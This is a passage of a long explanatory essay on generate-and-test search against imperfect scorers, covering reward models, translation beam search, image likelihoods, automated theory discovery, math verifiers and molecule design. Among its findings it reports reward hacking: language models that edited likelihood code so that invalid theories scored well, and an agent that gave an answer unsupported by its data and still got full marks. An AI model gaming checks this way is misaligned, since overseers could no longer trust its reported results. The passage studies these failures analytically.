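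Their model has a large pool of possible answers, whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. This fraction, the overlap, represents how often an answer in the training comparisons is also a candidate for a new question. The searcher sees the results of M comparisons and then picks a relevant answer. Whatever method the searcher uses, the average gain over the generator is at most

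σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two independent halves. One uses the divergence to limit the gain in average true score, and it would hold even if the search used the true scores directly. The generator picks without regard to the scores, so the true score of its pick follows the normal distribution. If search moves the generator's distribution by K nats and raises the average true score by Δ, a standard inequality gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2 for any positive t. The last term reflects how rare high scores are under a normal distribution. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, the value that makes the limit tightest, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

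M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the new question. Even a searcher who knew their exact scores could do no better than take the highest, and the highest of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log 2pM). The extra 1 in the exact formula allows for falling back on an average answer.

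With 300,000 comparisons and an overlap of 0.01, 2pM is 6,000, so the data support a divergence of at most log 6,001, or 8.7 nats. Best-of-N reaches that divergence at about N = 16,000. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of data.

| Comparisons | Divergence supported (nats) | Equivalent N | Upper limit on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 165 | 2.87σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 1,630 | 3.58σ |
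| 300,000 | 8.7 | 16,300 | 4.17σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 163,000 | 4.69σ |

These are upper limits, and a real scorer may do much worse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some scorer comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit once the data set is large enough, but 300,000 comparisons are too few at this overlap. Their construction ranks √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. Here that means 774 answers, of which about eight are relevant to any one question. The best of eight averages only about 1.4σ above the mean.

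The scorer in the proof rates each answer at its expected true score given the comparisons. Under the model's assumptions, these ratings are correct on average for whatever answer the search selects, so the true score can level off but more search never lowers it. Too little data alone would therefore produce a plateau, while a peak followed by a decline shows that the trained network falls short of this ideal scorer.

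### Testing the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, generated 600 responses to each, and had the gold model compare them in 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every scorer, they tried a range of values of N and recorded the highest average gold score.

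For the smallest scorer, this peak followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve proportional to √M had an R² of 0.803, and a straight line 0.571. Plain log M fit almost equally well, at 0.990, because increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent, and the two curves have almost the same shape over so short a range. Statistical tests favoured the square root of log M for the two larger scorers. When the researchers added random noise that flipped a third of the labels, all the fits became slightly worse, and plain log M fit marginally better for the smallest scorer. These results are strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M, but only modest evidence that it follows the square root of log M.

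These fits describe how high the gold score got, not the N at which it stopped rising. The advice to set the divergence budget near log(pM) has therefore been tested less than the limit on the gain. The search also ended at 8.0 nats, short of the 8.7 that the largest data set could support if the overlap were 0.01. Stopping at the peak, as the experiment did, requires a gold model to find it.

### Optimizing without a limit

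*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that can find and carry out the best possible plan for its proxy. It gives a lower bound on how much information about people's real preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be safe. The bound is a number that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the attainability. Attainability is the chance that a fully capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. Naming one safe outcome is of little use if it turns out to be unattainable, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of alternatives.

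Suppose the safety threshold is a value of 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and the attainability is one in a million. The first number is then about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic systems, such as coding agents, to require far more.

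The main weakness is the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a value, but the clusters' values are still independent of one another. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, and a network that learned the regularities would need fewer labels. More hopefully, the paper also proves that however little information the designer can supply, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree beats acting without any information, though it gives no procedure for finding that degree.

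### From answers to theories

The rise and fall also occurs when correctness is checked against known answers instead of judged by a reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-N accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N grew. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used an exact check of correctness to measure the damage from reinforcement learning. Scorers that overrated bad behaviour drew the generator towards it, while those that underrated good behaviour mainly wasted training signal. The ordering held in an independent implementation, but the fitted coefficients did not. I expect α and β won't carry over either, so a scorer for scientific theories would need its own measurements.

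These experiments also miss any gap between the synthetic gold model and the truth, because they measure only the gap between the scorer and the gold model. In the riddle example, the gold model rated a pothole above a sponge, so the experiment counts that choice as an improvement. The scorer and the gold model may also share faults, especially if they come from the same family. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated writer began with the same line. When the researchers asked a different judge to compare the verdict-only writers with those trained by reasoning judges, it chose the verdict-only writers in just 42 of 80 cases. A theory's true score depends on how the world works, so agreement between the scorer and the gold model does not rule out a mistake they share.

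The data limit applies less directly here. It assumes that a scorer has no information about answers missing from its training comparisons, whereas a network may learn general signs of a good theory. A scorer that estimates likelihoods also learns from observations of the world, not only from people's judgments. But new theories may have little in common with old ones, which corresponds to a very small overlap. If p is one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the same 300,000 comparisons support a search over at most 18 candidates.

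For a scorer that depends on labels, a search ten times larger needs about ten times as many labels. Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the upper limit on the gain by only 12 percent, and doubling the limit would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. Since a reliable label for a theory can require an experiment, a search can easily grow too large for the labels available.

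## When the score is a likelihood

Searching against a likelihood can produce the same rise and fall in quality as searching against a reward model's rating, even though a likelihood might seem safer because it comes from data and doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Machine translation researchers ran into this five years before the experiments on reward models. A translation network learns from millions of sentences that people have already translated, and training raises the probability it gives to those translations.

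### The most probable translation

A neural translation network writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next word and to a stop symbol that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and the stop symbol. The natural goal is to find the most probable translation, and researchers mostly used beam search to look for it. The beam width is the number of partial translations the search keeps at each step.

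In the statistical systems that preceded neural networks, wider beams typically found translations that were both more probable and better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this held for neural systems in eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality, measured with BLEU (overlap with a human translation), peaked at some width and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Wider beams did worse mainly because they returned shorter translations. Dividing each log-probability by the translation's length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped beyond that.

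*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that a Russian–English system scored more than 20 BLEU points lower with a beam of 1,000 than with a beam of 10. At the larger beam, the output had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3 percent of the translations were empty.

Even a beam of 1,000 covers a tiny fraction of the possible translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search that is guaranteed to find the most probable one. It starts with a complete translation from beam search, then works through the alternatives. Because adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, the search abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one so far. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

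| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search gave good results only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed it for 53.6 percent of the sentences. A larger and more carefully tuned network reduced the share of sentences whose most probable translation was empty to 25.8 percent.

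### Why the empty sentence wins

Suppose the network gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7 to the twentieth power, or about 0.0008. If the network also gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation scores higher. But random sampling from the same network would produce an empty translation only about once in a thousand tries. The other 99.9 percent of the probability is spread over a huge number of wordings, each with only a little. Statisticians call the most probable outcome the mode, and it can be very different from a typical outcome. Longer sentences spread the probability more thinly, which fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search returned the empty translation for almost all sentences of more than 40 word pieces.

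A probability of 0.001 is still far too high, since human translators almost never leave a sentence blank. But training hardly penalizes this mistake. Giving a thousandth of the probability to the blank translation adds about 0.001 nats per sentence to the loss, while the 20-word translation above has a loss of 7.1 nats. A network can therefore do very well on the usual test, the average log-probability of held-out human translations, and still rank the wrong sentence first.

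Stahlberg and Byrne list several explanations from other researchers for the preference for short outputs. One is that training teaches the network to predict each next word but doesn't create a wide enough margin between a correct translation and a truncated one. Another is noise in the training data. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) provides evidence of a related fault involving training "translations" that are copies of the original sentence. In an English–French system, the share of outputs that were copies rose from 2.6 percent with a beam of 1 to 3.5 percent with a beam of 20. Adding artificial copies to another training set, at a noise level of 10 percent, more than halved accuracy at every beam width above 1. On the clean part of the data, wider beams improved quality.

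A network that gives a high probability to copying the source sentence may be modelling its data correctly. If one translator in a hundred copies the sentence, the copy should have a probability of 0.01, which is more than any particular wording of a long translation gets. A better fit to the data would therefore not stop the copy from outscoring the translations.

Several repairs worked reasonably well. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* reports that a tuned bonus for every word recovered 22 BLEU points at a beam of 1,000, although the best corrected result still came from a narrower beam. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) used a better stopping rule to gain 0.9 points over ordinary length normalization. Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the translation length in advance and ran exact search on about half of their test set. Exact search scored 37.0 at the length beam search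 had chosen, the same as beam search, and 37.9 at the length of the human translation. So almost all the harm came from comparing translations of different lengths, and searching harder was safe without those comparisons.

Such a repair requires knowing which feature is scored wrongly. Length is easy to measure and the failure was obvious, but a scorer of scientific theories might have a bias that nobody has thought to measure. A narrow beam can be used without identifying the bias, but *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes using one to cover up the length problem as "fighting fire with fire." A system that relies on a narrow beam may also depend on weak search for its good results, in which case improving only the search would make the system worse.

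### Images from the wrong dataset

Image models provide a second example. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained networks to estimate the probability density of images, using small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. Three types of network then gave photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs of the kinds of objects they had trained on. One type, a flow-based model, computes likelihoods exactly, so approximation error can't explain its result. The fault lay in the learned distribution or in how the researchers used it.

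A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposes an explanation that points to the second possibility. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 110 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But there are so many sequences with about 70 heads that nearly every real run is one of them. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set, and 100 heads is not in it. Likewise, an image can have a higher density than real photographs and still be nothing like them.

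Their remedy is to flag images whose likelihoods are unusually high or low compared with those of the training data. This caught the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that unfamiliar images with high likelihoods tend to be simpler than the training images, much as the overrated translations were shorter.

The coin's probabilities are exactly right, so the mode can be atypical even when the scorer is perfect. The image networks may still have been inaccurate, and some of the excess likelihood may well have been error. But better training alone would not make a high likelihood a sign of a good image.

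### Errors that add up over observations

The likelihood of a theory is the probability it gives to a fixed set of observations, whereas translation and image models give a probability to the candidate itself. A theory therefore gains nothing from being short or bland unless it also predicts what happened. The bias toward short or bland candidates would return if a language model's probability for the text of a theory served as its prior. And when a network estimates the likelihoods, its errors add up over the observations.

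Suppose that the right theory leads each of its N rivals by an average of δ nats per observation, and that the network's estimate for each observation has an independent error with standard deviation s. After n observations, the right theory's lead is nδ. Because the errors partly cancel, the total error for a rival has a standard deviation of only s√n. But the search picks out the luckiest of N rivals, whose total error is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. The right theory usually stays ahead if nδ is greater than s√n × √(2 log N), which means that it needs roughly

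n = 2s² log N / δ²

observations. With s = 1, δ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, that is about 1,400. The formula leaves out the error in the right theory's own score, which matters much less.

Independent errors are therefore manageable if there is plenty of data. Going from 1,000 rivals to a million only doubles the observations needed, to about 2,800. The size of the lead matters more. If the closest rivals are 0.05 nats behind, outscoring 1,000 of them takes about 5,500 observations. Longer searches also tend to find closer rivals.

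Systematic errors add up across observations, so more data can make the scorer more confident in a wrong theory. Suppose the network overrates one rival by 0.15 nats per observation, which means overestimating each probability by about 16 percent. With δ = 0.1, the rival gains 0.05 nats on the right theory with every observation. After 100 observations it is 5 nats ahead, so it looks about 150 times as probable as the right theory if their priors are equal. After 1,000 observations it is 50 nats ahead.

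Systematic errors also limit how many candidates a search can consider, and more data does not remove this limit. Suppose the errors vary from rival to rival with a standard deviation of 0.04 nats per observation. The largest of ten such errors averages about 0.06 nats, which is less than the right theory's lead of 0.1. The average rises to 0.10 for the largest of 100 errors and 0.13 for the largest of 1,000. A scorer that is typically accurate to within about 4 percent per observation can therefore be good enough for ten candidates but fail with 1,000.

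*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, a system that relies on estimated likelihoods. A language model writes theories as simulation programs and revises them. These programs can be run but often have no formula for their likelihood, so a pretrained network estimates the likelihood of each observation from simulated data, and the system multiplies these estimates together. Wahl and colleagues prove that the system's weights for the theories approach the true posterior as the number of theories grows, under conditions that include an exact likelihood. They acknowledge that the estimated likelihoods may be biased. In a test without a language model, the system reliably concentrated on the right theory out of 20. This is encouraging, but with only 20 candidates, systematic errors in the estimates have little chance to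 determine which theory wins.

The image experiments suggest one way such a bias could arise. ModelSMC's network learns what a theory predicts from data simulated with that theory. If the theory is wrong, the real observations may look unlike anything the network was trained on. Its estimates may therefore be least reliable for the theories that should score lowest.

### Overfitting with an exact likelihood

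Selecting by exact likelihood can also produce the wrong theory, for a different reason. Suppose 1,000 rules each predict ten fair coin tosses at random. The chance that at least one rule gets all ten right is 62 percent. A theory that treats such a rule as certain has a likelihood of 1, against 0.001 for the theory that the coin is fair. Both likelihoods are correct, but the rule will be right about the next toss only half the time.

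The prior corrects for this because it halves with every extra bit in a rule's description. A rule that specifies a particular sequence of ten tosses needs ten bits to write it down, which lowers the rule's prior probability enough to cancel its advantage in likelihood.

New data can show whether a winner is overfitted. The lucky rule has one chance in 1,024 of predicting ten more tosses correctly. But rescoring the winner on new data can miss a systematic error in a learned scorer, because a network that overrates a theory's predictions on the first 1,000 observations will probably do the same on the next 1,000. Comparing the theory's predictions directly with new observations, without the network, would be more informative.

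Most scientific theories have adjustable parameters, such as a growth rate, and more parameters make a theory more flexible. One way to penalize this flexibility is to average the likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by a prior. This average is called the evidence. A flexible theory may fit the data very well at a few parameter values, but it fits badly at most of them, which lowers the average. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is an approximation that takes less computation. It starts with the maximum log-likelihood and subtracts half of log n nats for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. With 25 observations, an extra parameter must improve the log-likelihood by more than 1.6 nats to raise the score.

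The evidence is only as trustworthy as the prior on the parameters. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) warns that a language model that chooses the allowed parameter ranges after seeing the data can inflate the evidence by narrowing them around the best fit. For a theory with four parameters, making every range ten times narrower can multiply the evidence by up to 10,000, adding 9.2 nats to its log, without changing the best-fit predictions. Murphy suggests fixing the ranges from physical considerations before seeing any results, or judging new ranges only on later data.

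### Theories that run as programs

When a theory is written as a program that assigns probabilities to data, no neural network has to estimate its likelihood. This removes the systematic errors of a learned estimate and prevents a theory from being selected because its wording confuses the scorer. In the systems described here, the language model proposes theories and ordinary numerical code scores them.

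In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) had GPT-4 write statistical theories as programs. PyMC, a standard statistics package, fitted each program, which was scored on how well it predicted each observation from all the others. GPT-4 then saw the best programs along with written criticism and proposed new ones. The researchers compared GPT-4's programs with ones written by human experts on four real datasets, a simulated version of each, and a simulated version of each with no labels identifying the subject. GPT-4's programs matched the experts' in nine of the 12 comparisons.

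The counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura were one of the exceptions. GPT-4 proposed logistic growth, a standard theory in ecology that can't reproduce the population's early decline, and scored 31 nats worse than the expert program. On the simulated counts without labels, it proposed a fourth-degree polynomial and came close to the expert. The scorer worked properly in both cases, but GPT-4 didn't include the better-fitting program among its candidates when it knew the data were about birds. The polynomial isn't a good theory of falcon populations either, because it doesn't explain why the population changed, and its predictions beyond the observed years eventually grow without limit or fall below zero.

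Murphy's Model Discovery Agent also chooses its own experiments. In one set of tests, it has to find the law governing the speed of a simulated chemical reaction, starting with three measurements and choosing 22 more. It begins with nine textbook laws and up to 12 proposals from a language model, and requests more proposals when the best law predicts badly. Code fits each law to the measurements and ranks the laws by BIC. The agent needed fewer experiments than its competitors to reach a given accuracy.

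However, the agent did not always find the right law. Even with exact calculation, a search can choose a wrong formula that happens to fit the measurements. Murphy gives three examples, each after 15 measurements. In the first, the agent recovered the true law almost perfectly. In the second, it multiplied the true law by three unnecessary factors but still predicted accurately enough to pass the test. In the third, the speed was proportional to a power of one concentration, but the agent chose a law that levels off at high concentrations and failed the test.

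A competing system, LLM-AutoSciLab, did worse on the second example, proposing a law in which the reaction speed depended on roughly the 26th power of the temperature. Its paper, *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), describes similar failures in other methods. In a simulated mechanics problem, searches driven by goodness of fit reached low errors with the wrong mechanism, in one case by adding a sine wave that was absent from the true law. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the right law for that problem, and the paper attributes this to choosing experiments that distinguish rival theories. Such experiments increase δ, the right theory's lead per observation, which is more efficient than repeating measurements on which all the theories agree.

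A computer can run some theories whose likelihood it can't calculate exactly. Murphy also tested the agent on simulated nerve cells whose ion channels open and close at random. The likelihood of a deterministic theory of the cell is easy to calculate, but that of a random theory requires a sum over every possible hidden history, so the agent estimates it from 128 simulated histories. Allowing estimates let the agent consider random theories, which in one example had a prediction error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for deterministic theories ranked by BIC.

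These estimates contain errors too, and a search will favour theories whose estimates happen to come out high. But the errors come mainly from chance in the simulations, so a researcher can remove most of them by scoring the winner again with new random numbers and more simulated histories. Retraining a neural scorer may not remove its errors in the same way.

### What running the theory does not fix

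A program can get a high likelihood score even if it is not a valid model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, a system that searches for theories of how people learn, plan and remember. Each theory is a program that predicts a person's next choice. An earlier system, GeCCo, also let the language model change the code that calculates the likelihood. When Kwon and colleagues ran GeCCo 15 times, six of the final theories were invalid. Some used the choice they were supposed to predict as an input, and others had errors in the likelihood calculation, such as probabilities that didn't add up to one.

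DisCo keeps the likelihood calculation in fixed code and tests every theory before scoring it. One test scrambles the later data and checks whether the earlier predictions change. All 15 of its final theories were valid, partly because many of the final checks were the same ones it had applied during the search. When the tests and a component that removes redundant parameters were both switched off, the average BIC score in one setting improved from 221 to 158 (lower is better). But of the programs the search accepted in that setting, 17.8 percent gave different answers to the same input and 2.5 percent depended on the choice they were predicting. Kwon and colleagues suspect that such violations made some of the scores look better than they should have.

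Exact scoring also can't identify the true theory if nobody proposed it. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of convenient parameter ranges by setting priors with fixed rules, and their system had the lowest final prediction error on all four of their benchmarks. But they point out that its probabilities apply only within the current pool of theories, which may not include the true one. In the coin example, leaving out the 70 percent theory would raise the posterior of the fair coin from 0.65 to 0.80 with no new tosses. A theory can reach a probability of 99 percent in such a system just because the other theories in the pool fit the data much worse.

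How often the true theory gets proposed depends on the generator. In *auto-psych* (2026), researchers removed a psychological theory from the system's starting set and generated data from it. The best theory the system found consistently matched the removed one better than any starting theory did. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) reports a bias towards well-known theories, but extra search was useful with a reliable scorer. Its system took five rounds to recover simple strategies, such as alternating between options, and up to 20 to approximate stranger ones, such as going against the majority.

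A theory stated only in words can become many different programs, depending on how someone fills in the missing details, and each program has its own likelihood. If a system tries 100 programs for one theory and five for another, and keeps the best score for each, the first theory has 20 times as many chances to fit the data by luck, so the comparison is unfair even if every likelihood is exact.

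## Generate-and-test systems for answers, programs, molecules and research ideas

A generate-and-test system succeeds only if the generator produces at least one good candidate and the scorer picks it. Researchers measure the generator's part as coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Coverage doesn't depend on the scorer, and adding candidates never lowers it. The scorers in use range from a language model's opinion of a research proposal to a program that checks every step of a proof.

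### Answers to mathematics problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 grade-school problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second network, often called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The verifier is closer to a probability estimator than to a reward model because its labels came from known answers, not people's preferences.

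The best-rated of 100 solutions from a 6-billion-parameter generator, chosen by a scorer of the same size, was slightly more accurate than a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter generator. The share of problems solved rose up to 400 candidates per problem, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches turn up wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. The labels may have contributed, since some training solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning and the scorer learned to count them as correct.

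In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much a better scorer could improve results. They drew up to 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 solutions to 98.44 percent with 10,000. They then chose answers by majority vote, by a reward model's rating and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, however, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

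Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, but a scorer could if the solution shows signs of being right. To check for such signs, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to the easier grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent. If the same is true of the harder problems, the reward model missed evidence that was in the solutions.

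Learned scorers have improved since then, but they still often fail to pick a correct candidate when there is one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads complete records of AI agents' attempts at practical computing tasks and rates each attempt from 1 to 20. The system averages all 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of taking the most probable one. It does this eight times for each of three criteria.

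| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt succeeds | Selected attempt succeeds | At least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection captured 38 percent of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25 percent on the second. On SWE-Bench Verified, the three attempts came from three different models. The best model solved 76.8 percent of the tasks by itself, so choosing among all three attempts added only 1.4 points. The scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was older than the models whose attempts it scored, and a newer one would probably do better. These searches stopped at five candidates, so they provide little evidence about a search over a thousand.

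*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates the scorer's contribution by keeping the candidates fixed. A small language model answered 512 grade-school problems 32 times each. The experimenters then used a perfect checker to select answers, and deliberately flipped some of its verdicts. With no verdicts flipped, the checker found a right answer to 77.2 percent of the problems, which is every problem that the model had answered correctly at least once. Flipping 10 percent of the verdicts reduced this to 53.1 percent, flipping 30 percent reduced it to 28.7 percent, and flipping 50 percent reduced it to 21.1 percent, no better than picking at random.

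A 10 percent error rate lowers accuracy so much because wrong answers often outnumber right ones. If 2 of 32 answers are right, the checker accepts, on average, about 1.8 of them and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. A random pick from the accepted answers is right only about 38 percent of the time.

Random flips are also the easy case, because checking again would expose most of them. Real scorers tend to repeat their mistakes and to share them with other scorers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges removes only the errors that a minority of them make.

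Iyengar proves that in a large search, adding judges lowers accuracy exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Suppose one judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, while a panel accepts 88 and 36 percent. The panel's acceptance rate is 1.1 times as high for right answers but 1.2 times as high for wrong ones, so it picks a right answer less often than the single judge does. Real judges met this condition on the MATH problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

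Error rates differ widely between scorers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, one language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers to the 500 MATH problems and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A specialized reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. A strict scorer like this suits a long search, where losing good candidates is acceptable as long as the generator keeps producing more. The 2.0 percent figure may understate the error rate in actual use, though, because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

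### Research ideas

Scorers have much less evidence to use when rating research ideas, because nobody knows how good an idea is until someone has carried it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, then used an AI ranker to pick the most promising. Expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas more novel than ideas written by human experts.

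In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned AI or human ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. After execution, ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas no longer scored higher, and on many measures the human ideas did.

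This would be expected if the AI ranker and the human reviewers both favoured ideas that sound original, but the drop may not come from the ranking. The experiment didn't include AI ideas picked at random, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from hard selection and how much from flaws common to all the AI ideas.

Developers of automated research systems want AI judges to do this reviewing. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models review 75 AI-written papers. The scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had a rank correlation of 0.907, while GPT-5.4's scores correlated with either at only about 0.32. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the high figure as evidence that automated review is reliable, but two judges that make the same mistakes would agree just as closely. Part of the agreement may also come from one easy distinction, since both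 judges scored papers from one of the five systems more than twice as high as the others.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether models can predict which research will succeed. They wrote questions based on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, on advances published after each model's training data ended. Some questions asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, and mixed real advances with altered versions. No model scored above 52.6 percent on these, where guessing scores 50. Other questions asked which of four approaches would solve a problem. GPT-5.4 scored 79.2 percent on those, where guessing scores 25.

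The multiple-choice result is encouraging for best-of-N, which only needs the scorer to rank candidates correctly, but the yes-or-no errors are worrying. GPT-5.4 rejected one real finding about opioid drugs partly because it was so novel and narrow, and accepted a false, altered version. A scorer that marks down specific and surprising claims would discard many of the candidates that a search for discoveries is meant to find.

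Even a finished analysis with the right conclusion can be hard to judge. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents questions about gene activity in individual cells, then repeated the questions with data edited to remove or reverse the evidence. Agents running on Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 percent with no data. An agent answered correctly and also responded to both kinds of edit only 41 percent of the time. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene in question was missing from the data, named it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks.

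The agents were probably relying on prior knowledge, because when Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The benchmark's own score and AI judges could both reward answers that ignored the reversed evidence. A search that used such scores to select research results would favour agents that recall the accepted answer, which does not yet exist for a new discovery.

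### Molecules and proteins

Drug designers often search for molecules using a learned model that predicts some property, such as whether a molecule will block a particular protein. The model learns from laboratory measurements, but a search can still exploit its peculiarities. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*. They split the measurements into two halves and trained the scorer on one. They also trained two control models that the search never used, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half.

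If the search is finding molecules that really have the property, all three models should rate them highly. If the scorer rates them higher than the control trained on the same half of the data does, this suggests that the search is exploiting accidents of the scorer's training. A wider gap with the control trained on the other half suggests that it is also exploiting peculiarities of the scorer's data. Renz and colleagues found that the search raised the scorer's ratings above those of both controls, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to the scorer.

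*Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) disputes part of the diagnosis. It attributes the failures to the predictive models, not the search algorithms, and shows that with suitable models, the molecules found by the search also score well on the controls. The two findings are compatible, because a search can only exploit errors that the scorer makes. However, the controls may share the scorer's mistakes, as a gold reward model may.

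Protein designers use a similar safeguard and then test the designs in the laboratory. *One-Shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. BindCraft adjusts a candidate until one version of the structure predictor AlphaFold2, trained on groups of proteins that bind together, predicts a good fit. It then checks the candidate with another version, trained only on single proteins. In laboratory tests, between 10 and 100 percent of the designs attached to their targets, depending on the target. Earlier design projects often had to test thousands of candidates to find a few that worked.

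BindCraft optimizes hard against a learned scorer, so these results are good evidence that heavy search can produce candidates that work in reality. Success varied by target, however, and on the hardest one about nine in ten designs that had passed the computer checks failed in the laboratory. Only a small number of designs are tested there, so such failures go undetected among the rest.

### Programs and their tests

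Testing a program has an advantage over all these scorers because it means running the program instead of scoring how it looks. A unit test gives the program a sample input and compares its output with the correct one. But a wrong program can pass if the tests leave out the cases it gets wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these false passes limit what a search can achieve, however many programs it tries.

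Suppose that one attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and that the tests pass a correct program with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If the system submits the first program that passes, the probability that this program is correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

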